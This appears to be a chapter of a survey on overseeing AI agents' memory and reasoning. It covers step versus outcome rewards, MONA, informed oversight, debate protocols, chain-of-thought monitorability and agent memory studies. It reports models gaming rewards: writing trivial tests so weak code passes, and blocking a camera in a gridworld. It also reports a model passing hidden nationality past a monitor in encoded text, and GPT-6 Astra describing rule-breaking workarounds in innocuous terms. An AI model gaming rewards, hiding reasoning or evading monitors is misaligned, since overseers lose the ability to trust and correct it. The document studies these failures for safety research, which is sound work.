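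### Scoring steps against scoring answers

Researchers have compared rewards for steps and rewards for answers most thoroughly in mathematics, where people can read the steps and a program can check the answers. Uesato and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, found that the two kinds of feedback led to similar rates of wrong answers on primary-school problems, and that feedback on answers needed fewer labels. But correct reasoning required either feedback on steps or a learned scorer that imitated such feedback. With these methods, they cut the share of correct answers that rested on faulty reasoning from a previous best of 14.0% to 3.4%.

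In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues found that judging steps had a clearer advantage on harder problems. They trained a process reward model on about 800,000 human labels for individual steps. When the model picked the best of many candidate solutions, 78.2% of its choices were correct, compared with 72.4% for a model trained on final answers.

DeepSeek tried process reward models, which score each reasoning step, while developing R1 but dropped them for three reasons. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, an intermediate step is hard to check, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. Third, a model trained against a learned scorer finds ways to exploit it, so developers must keep retraining the scorer. DeepSeek still considered such scorers useful for ranking finished answers, which is how Lightman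 and colleagues had used theirs.

All three objections apply to memory writes. The second is stronger for them than for algebra, because the value of a memory write depends on what the model does next, while a line of algebra is right or wrong regardless. Yu and colleagues describe a gradual move from human preferences to rewards based on simple rules, and MemAgent is part of that move. Work on step scorers has continued, though, and Qiao and colleagues tested a process reward model in 2026. When a program can check the answer, rewards for the final answer are easy to compute and hard to beat. Step scores matter most when the answer is difficult to check or when people care how the system reached it.

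### Rewarding steps without passing results back

Adding scores for steps does not by itself stop an agent from exploiting a faulty final reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each step also gets credit for later rewards, so the agent learns steps that both look good and set up a high score. MONA, the method that Lindner discussed on AXRP, removes the second part. Only the immediate reward $r^I$ and the approval $r^A$, a forecast made without seeing later results, affect the choice of action $a$:

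$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \left[ r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) \right]$$

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In each, both methods used the same step rewards, but only ordinary training passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

In the first setting, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the test cases for correctness but not for how well they covered the problem. After ordinary training, the model wrote correct but very simple tests, often with the same expected output, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. This earned a high reward, but the code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better code. The researchers had prompted the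 model to act as a bad programmer at the start, to leave room for improvement, so the size of the effect may not carry over to normal use.

The second setting comes closest to a memory write. The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text, which served as its memory of the application. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time.

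With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. To confirm the cause, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in each application, and the model's performance fell sharply. The first step had passed the information to the second in a form that the monitor missed. With MONA, the same change made no difference, and the model scored about as well as it could without knowing the nationality.

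A further analysis with a fixed decision-maker showed how the habit developed. Ordinary training first produced a trick that needed little coordination between the steps, then a more effective one in which each step adapted to the other. No one designed this code or suggested it to the model.

The result is weaker evidence about the monitor. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the outcome was much the same. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality. The MONA agent's main protection was that its first step gained nothing from the second.

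The third setting was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole, after which the camera would end the episode. It could get more reward by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. The researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent planned. With MONA's one-step horizon and accurate approval, it did the intended task, but with longer horizons it blocked the camera. When they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all, but at some horizons it still performed well without blocking the camera.

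Farquhar and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version of the work at a machine learning conference in 2025. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reproduced and extended the grid experiment, whose code is public. Outsiders cannot repeat the two language-model experiments exactly because the training procedure includes proprietary details.

### The price of ignoring results

Training with MONA yields less measured reward almost by definition, since ordinary training maximises that reward directly. In the loan task, the model lost the advantage from using nationality, which nobody wanted it to have, but in other tasks the loss would matter. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, because no reviewer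 would have approved it in advance. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, and suggested better monitoring first. They also warned developers not to combine full-length reinforcement learning with a monitor's penalty unless they can tolerate hidden reasoning.

MONA also doesn't prevent an agent from cheating within a single step. In the programming task, for example, the agent could write code that contains the tests' expected outputs.

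One way to improve the approval is to check what each step leads to. Developers automatically label steps for process reward models this way, and it solves policy dependence, but it also restores the problem that MONA was meant to remove. Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of it in the loan task, where a fixed copy of the model made the decision and the result served as approval for the rewritten text. The agent soon learned to pass on the nationality again, because the fixed copy responded to it.

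Memory-R1 also trains its manager with a fixed reader and a reward for the result. A fixed reader prevents the two models from inventing a code together, but the writer can still discover something the reader already responds to. This does little harm when the answer key is right and the writer can gain only by helping the reader answer correctly, but it is dangerous when the final reward is wrong in a way nobody has noticed. The most accurate score for a write includes all its effects on the reward, which may include some the designers would not want.

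Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank ways of giving approval by how much they depend on results. In the safest, the reviewer imagines finishing the task themselves and approves a step if it would help. The reviewer would then approve a memory write only if they could read it back correctly, which would fix the memory's code in advance. The researchers prove that if approval correctly reflects what an expert would go on to achieve, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert.

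They expect a less strict version to be the right choice more often. In this version, the reviewer predicts how useful the step will be when the agent itself continues, so the agent can carry out plans that the reviewer could not. But this brings back policy dependence, because the reviewer must again guess how the agent will read its notes. In both versions, a reviewer who sees no use for the note about Monday's tests will score it low, and no later reward will correct the mistake if the note would have saved a week's work in three months' time.

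## The case for a better-informed reviewer

A reviewer who scores a step before seeing its results can reward only the benefits they foresee. The fourth answer keeps this scoring but helps the reviewer foresee more, by providing AI assistance and access to what the system knew when it acted. Christiano described the main obstacle in a post of 1 March 2016 and called it the *informed oversight* problem. Agent A takes an action, agent B scores it, and training makes A's high-scoring actions more likely. B is the stronger agent, perhaps a person working with many AI copies, as in meta-execution. But B can still give the wrong score if A noticed something B missed.

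### A copied picture

Christiano's example is plagiarism. Suppose A has to produce an original picture and has access to a large collection of existing art. A could slightly alter an obscure picture and submit it. B may be a better painter and critic than A, but B has never seen the source, so the copy gets a high score. A only has to know one picture to copy it, while B might have to search the whole collection to detect the copying.

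Arbital's *Informed oversight* states what B's scores would have to be like. Let $U(y)$ be the real quality of action $y$ by B's standards, and $B(y)$ the score B gives it. The score should be an efficient estimate of the quality relative to A, which means that A cannot predict any error in it:

$$\mathbb{E}_A[B(y)] = \mathbb{E}_A[U(y)] \quad \text{for every action } y \text{ open to A}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_A$ is the average given everything A knows. B may make many mistakes, as long as A cannot tell which actions those mistakes favour. A then expects to score highest by doing good work. In the plagiarism example, A might expect a score of 0.9 for a copied picture whose real quality is 0.1, which gives it a reason to copy.

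The same standard applies to a memory write. If A expects to invert whatever it reads from cell 1724, B needs to know that too. If A has no idea how it will treat the cell, B can meet the standard without knowing either. A will then have no way to exploit the score, but the score may still be a poor guide to whether the write will help.

### One source among a trillion

Christiano also gave a toy model of the problem, in which the agents can query an oracle a limited number of times. The oracle is a function that anyone can look up one input at a time, and there is no other way to learn its outputs. In the version in *informed oversight*, a copy of the Arbital entry on LessWrong, A is supposed to produce a random string. A can cheat by choosing a random $x$ and submitting $O(111x)$, the oracle's output for $x$ with 111 written in front of it.

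Suppose $x$ has a trillion possible values. A needs one query to cheat. The oracle's outputs look random, so B cannot recognise the copy by examining it. If B can make a million queries, its chance of finding the source is one in a million. If B were given $x$, one query would be enough to confirm the copying. A's only advantage is that it has the input it chose, so making B more intelligent would not help.

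B could solve the toy problem by demanding that A generate its string with a provably random procedure. But according to the entry, this approach does not seem to extend to very different tasks. For example, nobody knows a comparable procedure that would prove a painting original.

William Saunders proposed to make cheating unprofitable even when B rarely detects it. *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* sets the penalty in inverse proportion to the chance of detection, a principle that Jeremy Bentham had applied to criminal punishment. If B catches a copy with probability $p$ and then deducts $c/p$, the expected reward for a copy that would otherwise score 0.9 is

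$$0.9 - p \cdot \frac{c}{p} = 0.9 - c$$

Any $c$ above 0.9 makes copying a losing choice, however small $p$ is. An agent that calculates expected rewards would therefore stop copying, but one that learns from experience might not, because it has to encounter the penalty first. With a one-in-a-million chance of detection, B would have only about a 10% chance of catching even one of 100,000 copied pictures. The penalty would also have to be around a million points, so a single false accusation could overwhelm everything else the agent had learned.

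### Why A would keep its source to itself

B lacks only the source, so the obvious remedy is to ask A for it. Christiano considered training A to produce an explanation along with each action. Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* describes this as training A to maximise B's evaluation plus a measure of how informative the explanation is. The difficulty arises when a good explanation would lower the evaluation.

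Suppose explanations have an informativeness between 0 and 1, and the designer multiplies it by a weight $\lambda$. A can paint a clumsy original, about which there is little to explain, or it can copy:

| | B's evaluation | Informativeness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies and says nothing | 0.9 | 0 | $0.9$ |
| Copies and names the source | 0.1 | 1 | $0.1 + \lambda$ |
| Paints an original | 0.6 | 0.2 | $0.6 + 0.2\lambda$ |

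With these numbers, no weight $\lambda$ makes A paint an original. A does best by copying and saying nothing if $\lambda$ is below 0.8, and by copying and confessing if it is above 0.8. A confession at least tells B what happened, but the reward for informativeness then gives A a reason to do things it can confess to. Other numbers would allow a weight that works, but the designer would have to know those numbers in advance.

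### Watching what the agent looks up

B could instead examine how A reached its decision. If B could see and understand A's thought processes, B would have all the information A had, and the score could be an efficient estimate. *Informed oversight* objects that B would have to know something about A's mental architecture. Translators of activations are meant to solve this problem, but their descriptions still contain many false statements.

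Christiano was slightly more optimistic about agents that keep information in external memory, because a reviewer can watch what they look up. In the toy model, a record of A's queries would contain the input $111x$, and B could confirm the copying with one query. In the art example, if A consulted 200 pictures, B would have to compare the result with those 200 instead of the whole collection. A developer can keep such a record for a current agent by logging the files it opens, the searches it runs and the notes it retrieves, without relying on the agent's willingness to explain itself.

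The record is incomplete, though, because an agent may have seen the picture in training and be able to reproduce it from its weights without looking anything up. The record also doesn't show how the agent used what it read. A painter who looked at a picture and then decided to avoid its composition would leave the same record as one who copied it.

### What an uninformed reviewer costs

A cautious reviewer can avoid being misled by approving only what they understand. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano described an AI system that proposes a particle accelerator design and supports it with an inscrutable argument about physics. The people in charge can approve the design and see whether the consequences are good, or refuse because they do not understand it. If they always refuse, they permanently give up a large range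 of things the system could do.

If the reviewer gives a low score during training to every action whose benefits they cannot follow, the agent gains nothing from knowledge the reviewer lacks. For example, the agent might have learned that a certain pattern in test results precedes a failure several weeks later. If the reviewer sees no point in a note about the pattern, training makes such notes less likely, even though the agent knew enough to write a useful one. Developers who rewarded results instead would get more from the same agent, which would create commercial pressure to abandon the more careful method of having a reviewer score each action.

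B could be more generous and approve kinds of action that have worked out well before. People constantly rely on this sort of evidence, and an agent that could never use it would be severely limited. But this approach has the same weakness as rewarding results. Suppose an agent defending a computer network tries many measures, and one happens to stop the alarm from reporting attacks. The network's record then looks excellent, and a reviewer who trusts it will approve more measures of that kind. To avoid this, B has to know why the measure appeared to work, which A may know even if B doesn't.

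Informing the reviewer also takes computation. If running B takes ten times as much computation as running A, oversight uses less than the agent's own work only if B scores fewer than one in ten actions. For an agent that makes a thousand memory writes an hour, that means fewer than a hundred are scored. Training has to generalize from this sample to the rest.

### Which computations are worth keeping

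Even a reviewer who knows everything the agent knows now may have trouble judging what it will need later. Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, raised this objection in *ALBA requires incremental design of good long term memory systems*. ALBA was Christiano's plan for training a series of increasingly capable agents, in which people supervise each new agent with help from the previous one. An operator scores the agent's work in each episode. Some of that work is storing information for future episodes, so the operator has to judge how useful that information will be.

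Taylor thought physical observations posed little problem, because a robot can usually keep every photograph it takes. But an agent could store the results of all computations only by running every possible one, so somebody has to decide which are worth running now and saving for later. Operators might be able to guess this reasonably well without knowing much about the system, but in the worst case the right choice depends strongly on how the system thinks.

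Taylor compared this with two people studying for the same test. They will probably read different material and do different mental work. Access to the other's mental work would probably be of little use to either of them, because the memories would be in a "different mental language". But people have built good collective memories in the form of books. Books are much less efficient than personal notes because more than one person has to understand them, but a reviewer could judge them for the same reason. An operator who insists on notes that anyone could use may therefore lose some of the benefit of letting the agent write for itself.

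If the operators do not know which way of thinking the future system will use, they could store whatever would be useful under any of the likely ones. Ten candidates would require at most ten times as much long-term memory as one, and less if their needs overlap.

Taylor's main reply to her own objection is that the operators can solve the problem in stages. At first they only have to decide what a fairly weak system should store. Once trained, that system can help them decide what a somewhat stronger one should store, and so on. They never have to judge the needs of a very capable system unaided. Taylor calls this a good reason for optimism and concludes that people who expect the step-by-step approach to work in general should expect it to work here.

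Taylor was still uneasy, and thought storage between episodes was a good guess for where most of the alignment problem might be hidden in ALBA. To solve the storage problem in full generality, the operators would need a good idea of which computations will matter later, before they have had much feedback. She considered this at least as hard as having good prior expectations about the physical world and the results of computations. People who choose an indirect method like ALBA usually do so because they doubt that anyone can specify such expectations directly, so they should not expect to solve the whole storage problem before they have a highly capable system to help.

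Feedback can help with some of this. Researchers have trained systems that learn how to update a neural network, which is one case of learning what to retain. Taylor argued that such feedback covers only a limited number of episodes, so using it amounts to grouping them into longer ones. The agent then has to store information between episodes less often, but each episode takes longer to review, and she expected the total work to rise somewhat. Grouping also gives the agent a reason to influence later questions in the same group, for example by giving answers that lead to easier questions.

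The only commenter on Taylor's post questioned how good the memory has to be. They argued that the system need only match a benchmark AI, the unaligned system it competes with, while remaining open to human correction. Developers could match the benchmark by making a harmless version of whatever method it uses to decide what to store. The system could probably stay open to correction with no memory at all.

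This reply removes the need to predict every future computation, but the developers would still have to show that the adapted method is harmless. A storage method learned from final rewards could also keep unwanted information, like the hidden nationality in the MONA loan experiment. A reviewer would then again need to know what each stored item was for.

### Letting a second system look for the flaw

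Another way to inform the reviewer is to have two AI systems debate. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that one system defend an answer while the other attacks it, and that a person decide who won. They proved that, with optimal play, a judge with limited time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the calculation takes. With a single system and no opponent, the same judge could settle only problems whose answers come with a proof the judge can check quickly.

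The judge can manage this because the debaters narrow the dispute. Suppose one system submits a large change to a program and the other claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first traces the function step by step. The second disputes one step, where the function calls a library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the installed version is different, so the judge only has to check a version number.

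The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Real debaters can run into the *obfuscated arguments* problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the product of two large primes is itself prime. A fast test shows both debaters that the number has factors, but finding them would take far too long. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. The opponent knows that one of these claims is false but cannot tell which one to challenge.

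In *prover-estimator debate*, first published in 2025, the opponent estimates probabilities instead of having to find the flaw. In the corrected version, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), a prover called Alice splits her claim into subclaims, and an estimator called Bob gives a probability for each one. Alice then chooses a subclaim on which she thinks Bob is wrong and says whether his probability is too high or too low. They repeat this until they reach a question that a person can judge. Alice's reward is larger when Bob's error is larger, but only if she has its direction right.

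Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither system can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. The one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1 and Alice earns little. An argument therefore no longer wins when nobody can find its flaw.

The main theorem has two parts. Let $d$ be the number of levels of subclaims, and $\rho$ a measure of how sensitive the argument is to errors. An honest Alice who can answer all the subclaims has an expected reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on nearly all questions, whatever Bob does. And for every strategy Alice might adopt, honest or not, there is a strategy for Bob that limits her average reward:

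$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Alice's reward}] \le \frac{\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta$$

The small error $\eta$ shrinks as Bob uses more computation, and he needs only moderately more than Alice. Alice therefore does best by answering correctly.

### What the proof assumes

The honest Alice has to know the answer to every subclaim, and her argument has to be *stable*, meaning that if each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug. If two thirds of the studies support it, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so $\rho$ is 4. If 50 of 99 studies support it, one error is enough, so $\rho$ is 50. To be safe, the protocol rejects an unstable argument even if it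 is correct.

The original preprint's definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem. Three researchers who later joined the project found and fixed it. The corrected result still holds only on average over many questions. It shows that a suitable Bob exists, but the proof needs the true answers to construct him, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds an equally good strategy. Bob's computation also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each level, which rules out splitting a claim directly into 99 studies.

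*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun et al., 2026) removes several of these limits for the same class of problems. In its protocol, Alice states an answer to each subclaim. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors, and if it is too sensitive, she loses. Otherwise, the debate continues on a subclaim he picks at random, with more important subclaims more likely to be picked. If Alice's original answer is wrong, Bob catches her with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. This bound holds for every individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

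In an argument with three levels, 99 subclaims at each split and $\rho = 4$, checking everything would mean judging 970,299 claims at the bottom. A single debate catches a false answer with probability at least 1/64, so about 190 debates catch it 95% of the time, and a person judges at most one claim in each. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if its only information about human judgement comes from asking people questions. To do better, a protocol would have to use some knowledge of how people reach their judgements.

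These theorems assume that the person's answer to the final question is correct. It is also unclear whether systems can learn to debate this way. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested whether a critic helps a weak judge, but distinguished its method from the formal protocols. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) predicts that debaters will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

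### Whether debate reaches a step inside a computation

In one sense, debate can narrow to a single step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a standard way to divide the work of checking a proof. One debater claims that a checking procedure ran correctly, then that each half of the run was correct, and so on. For a run of 1,024 steps, ten halvings leave one step for a person to judge.

But these steps belong to an agreed checking procedure, where each has a known meaning, and are not the steps Alice took to find her answer. If her controller stored a 0 in cell 1724, nobody has to mention it in the debate. This helps a reviewer who only wants to know whether the answer is right, because Alice can think however she likes as long as she can defend the result. Debate doesn't help a reviewer who has to score the write itself unless someone turns the write into a claim, such as "the controller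 will invert this bit when it reads it".

Step-by-step runs are also a bad case for stability. A run is correct only if both halves are correct, so each halving has $\rho = 2$, and over ten levels $\rho^d$ is 1,024. Bob is then guaranteed no better chance of catching one wrong step than if he picked a step at random. The same problem arises with plagiarism. If Alice argues that a picture is original because it copies none of a million others, one false subclaim overturns the conclusion, so $\rho$ is a million. The protocols would reject that argument even when the picture is original, so she would need a different kind of argument.

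The amount a judge has to read is a smaller obstacle. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a function that a circuit of $s$ basic operations can compute, the judge needs to inspect at most $\log s + 3$ bits of the debate to decide it. For a circuit with a billion operations, that is about 33 bits. This result covers only the judge's reading, and the debaters still have to produce the right arguments.

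Debate may be better suited to judging whether a note is worth keeping than to checking an individual bit. Suppose Alice defends the note about Monday's failing tests by claiming that similar notes proved useful in two thirds of 99 earlier projects. No single project affects the result much, so the claim is stable, and Bob can examine a few projects at random. This works only if there are enough comparable projects and somebody recorded what happened to the notes. The evidence would also go out of date as training changes the agent.

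## Whether readable text shows what the agent will do

The case for plain-language memory depends on the assumption that a note keeps its ordinary meaning for the agent that reads it back. A reviewer who reads "the tests in this folder fail on Mondays" would then know roughly how the agent will use the note. If the assumption is wrong, the note is no easier to judge than the 0 in cell 1724, and it looks more trustworthy than it is. People who doubt the assumption have more reason to build translators, or to judge only results. Researchers couldn't test it properly in 2016, but they can now because the agents of 2026 write much of their working state in English.

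### Faithful text and monitorable text

A chain of thought is *faithful* if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. It is *monitorable* if a reader can use it to detect or predict what the model does. That reader, called the *monitor*, is usually another language model.

Text can be useful to a monitor without being faithful to the model's computation, and vice versa. Suppose a model rejects a loan because of the applicant's postcode but writes that the income was too low. This explanation is unfaithful, but if the model gives it only when the postcode decided the matter, a monitor could learn to treat it as a warning sign. Conversely, a 300-line proof might reflect the model's computation exactly and still be useless to a monitor that cannot follow it.

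*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) supports this distinction with two experiments on open models. In the first, DeepSeek-14B checked code for security flaws. The researchers found a pattern in its activations that accompanied its written statements that it had found a flaw. When they blocked this pattern, the model changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases. Blocking random patterns of the same kind changed between 5 and 11 verdicts. The difference is on the edge of statistical significance, so it is modest evidence that the written statements correspond to something the model uses.

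Three other language models then acted as a jury and classed each analysis as correct, partly correct or incorrect. They were given the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and a reference answer. The jury chose the right label 42% of the time, whereas always choosing the most common label would have been right 53% of the time. In one case, the jury accepted DeepSeek-14B's incorrect claim that a special character in the input would make a program reserve too little memory. The functions that measure and copy the text both stop at that character, so the program reserves enough.

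In the second experiment, the model answered multiple-choice questions after reading that an expert endorsed a wrong option. It switched from the right answer to the endorsed one on 48 questions. A monitor given the reasoning, the final answer and the correct answer correctly classified all 22 cases in a balanced sample. But a rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the reasoning may have contributed nothing. Seven attempts to find a compact part of the network responsible for the switch failed. In a selected set of cases, 73% of the chains of thought mentioned the expert, but Li and colleagues point out that a mention does not show what part the endorsement played in the computation.

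The first result shows that a monitor can fail for reasons unrelated to whether the models' text is faithful. In the second, a monitor succeeded, but whether the text was faithful remains unknown. Neither result shows that the text is misleading.

A reviewer who scores a memory write mainly needs monitorability, because the score depends on what the agent will do. Faithfulness still matters because it gives the reviewer reason to expect predictions to hold in new situations. Predictions based on the loan model's false explanation might fail after another week of training, because the link between that explanation and the postcode might disappear.

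### How researchers measure the two

The usual score for monitorability is called g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines it as the share of positive cases that the monitor catches, multiplied by the share of negative cases that it correctly clears:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}$$

A monitor that catches 80% of the answers a hint has changed and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72. One that flags every answer scores 0, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25.

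Faithfulness is harder to measure because nobody can observe the model's computation. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses a prediction test. A predictor sees a model's answer and chain of thought for one question, then predicts the model's answer to a slightly altered question. The score depends on how much more accurate this predictor is than one that did not see the chain of thought. This test is closer to the reviewer's task than most monitorability tests, which concern what happened in a completed run.

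*Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work in which different measures of faithfulness gave different results on the same data, so a conclusion about faithfulness can depend on the measure chosen. It also cites a finding that models can appear faithful yet be hard to monitor, because they leave key factors out of their reasoning.

### Why models write down their working

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to expect useful text from reasoning models. About 40 researchers wrote it, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. The paper starts with the structure of the transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all leading language models. Information passes upwards through the network's layers as it produces each word, so the model can get a result from a late layer back to an early one only by writing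 it down and reading it again.

A network with 60 layers can therefore do at most 60 layers of consecutive computation before it has to write something. If a calculation needs more than that, the network must write some of the intermediate results into the text, so the chain of thought acts as working memory.

This argument shows that the text of a long calculation contains information that the model uses, but not that people can understand it. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model could use words with completely different meanings that nobody can decode, which is the same problem as the 40,320 codes. They expect ordinary meanings by default because models first learn from an enormous amount of human text, which gives them a strong tendency to use words as people do.

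Models also tend to write out their reasoning when they do not need to. This has helped reviewers, because models that exploit a flaw in their scoring or follow an instruction planted on a website have often written that they are doing so. But this tendency is less dependable than a need to write out the reasoning, since training could remove it without making the model any worse at its tasks.

Korbak and colleagues named several developments that could make the text less useful. Training on results alone might make it drift from readable English. Rewarding text for looking good might make it reflect the model's decisions less accurately. A penalty for length might lead the model to skip important steps. New designs might let the model reason without writing. They recommended that developers measure monitorability regularly, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to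 release a model. Their paper is a position statement and reports no new experiments, but developers have since begun to publish such measurements.

### What OpenAI measured in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely available model, in September 2026. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, OpenAI acknowledged that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

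OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company measured this. After Astra performed a task, a monitor, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered a question about what Astra had done. The question could be whether a hint had affected Astra's answer, which steps Astra had taken to solve a problem, or whether it had exploited a flaw in the scoring. The monitor saw only the chain of thought, only the actions and final output, or all of these.

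A monitor that can read the chain of thought generally does much better than one given only actions, and it does better still when the chain of thought is long, which is good evidence that the text is informative. But Astra scored below its predecessor for most lengths when the monitor was given only the chain of thought, and also when it was given everything. Astra scored higher only when the monitor was given just its actions and output. OpenAI attributes most of the decline in chain-of-thought monitorability to Astra's shorter reasoning, which often left out the evidence a monitor needed and was sometimes empty.

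In two sets of tests, the gap remained even when the compared texts were equally long. In one set, patients' opinions shifted Astra's answers to health questions, but its chain of thought gave what looked like an independent reason for those answers. But Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than its predecessor's did. A reviewer who read only the chain of thought would have missed these acknowledgments.

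Another test used coding tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking a constraint. Astra often described its workaround as ordinary modularisation (dividing a program into parts), while GPT-5.6 Sol more often described similar steps as bypassing the constraint. OpenAI does not regard Astra's wording as necessarily deliberate. The wording still matters for memory, because a reviewer who later found "modularised the code" in the agent's notes would take the phrase in its usual sense.

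Two further measurements suggest that Astra's written text is less closely tied to its computation. OpenAI tested whether models could follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The UK AI Security Institute tested how hard a mathematics problem each model could solve without writing any working. It expressed difficulty as the time a person would need for problems that the model solves half the time:

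| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Follows instructions about the form of its reasoning, in texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Difficulty of problems solved without written working | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The second row bears on the argument about necessity. If a model needs written working to solve a 10-minute problem, the text must contain some of the solution. Astra can often solve such a problem without writing anything, so any working it does write may have little to do with how it reaches the answer. The institute cautioned that Astra's figure may be too high, because the model might have seen some of the problems in training.

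Tests of hidden and encoded reasoning generally suggest that Astra can keep a purpose out of its text when a task requires little written reasoning, but OpenAI found no sign that it can do so when a task requires a lot.

The institute also found Astra's reasoning more compressed than that of earlier models. The institute could generally understand the text, but unclear phrases had become more frequent. It had preliminary evidence that the reasoning becomes less readable in the later turns of a long task, when an agent is most likely to be using its own earlier notes. Outside reviewers may also be unable to read the original reasoning. The institute sometimes received summaries instead, and up to 80% of the summaries were missing in long simulated cyberattacks.

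Astra's monitorability declined even in tests that did not instruct it to evade monitors, though OpenAI stressed that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that did. OpenAI also stressed that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Reviewers still have reason for concern, because a model can behave better on average while giving them less evidence about any particular step.

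### How closely agents follow their own notes

A chain of thought usually serves one task, but stored notes can affect many later ones. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied agents that save a record of each task and how they handled it. For each new task, the agent retrieves the most similar records and uses them as examples.

The researchers tested three agents. One answered questions about health records by writing code, one planned the path of a car, and one identified attacks on a network. All started with a small memory, and the researchers varied which new records the agents could add. A language model checked the records in one version. In the strictest version, the researchers compared each result with the correct answer, as a stand-in for a careful human reviewer:

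| Records added to memory | Health records, accuracy | Driving, success rate | Network attacks, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.89% | 40.53% | 60.25% |
| All | 13.04% | 32.48% | 60.00% |
| Those a language model approved | 31.35% | 37.03% | 60.67% |
| Those that matched the correct answer | 38.86% | 50.94% | 63.33% |

Saving everything made the first two agents worse than saving nothing. The driving agent's memory grew from 180 records to 2,125, yet its success rate fell by 8 percentage points. Strict selection improved all three agents.

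Xiong and colleagues attribute this to *experience following*, the tendency of an agent's output to resemble a stored output when the new task closely resembles the stored one. The correlation is weak evidence, since similar tasks often have similar answers. A test with the driving agent is more convincing. The researchers retrieved the same records but replaced the agent's stored outputs with correct ones, and performance differed from the start. With the two looser ways of adding records, the gap widened as the agent saved more of its own mistakes and imitated them.

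An agent that follows its records is similar to the controller that copies cell 1724 instead of inverting it. This is partly reassuring, because a reviewer can expect a correct record to help with similar tasks and an incorrect one to do harm. The success of strict selection supports this expectation.

The agent uses a record of an earlier attempt more like an instruction to do the same again than a report of what happened. A person who reads "last time I turned left here" might wonder whether that was a good idea, but these agents often repeated the turn. A reviewer who approves an accurate record of a failed attempt could therefore make the agent fail again, unless the record clearly marks the attempt as a failure.

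A record can also be correct and still not be worth keeping. When Xiong and colleagues deleted records that had repeatedly led to poor results, the health agent's accuracy rose from about 39% to 42.65% and the network agent's from 63.33% to 67.67%, even though every added record had passed the strict check. Some records described tasks that looked similar to the new one but needed a different solution. When a less reliable language model did the checking, deletion lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.67% to 53.08%, so the method depends on good judgements of the later results.

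### How an error can outlast the note that contained it

Many agents store general rules as well as records of particular tasks. Rules are shorter and easier to review, but they can leave out the conditions under which they hold. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a mistaken rule could persist after being deleted.

Suppose an agent writes the rule "tests in this folder fail on Mondays, so skip them", and somebody then fixes the date bug that caused the failures. The agent still skips the tests every Monday, so its records contain no test results for those days. A reviewer deletes the rule. Later, the agent summarises its records and concludes that the folder's tests do not run on Mondays, which brings back the old error in different words. Wang and colleagues call this *error reproduction*.

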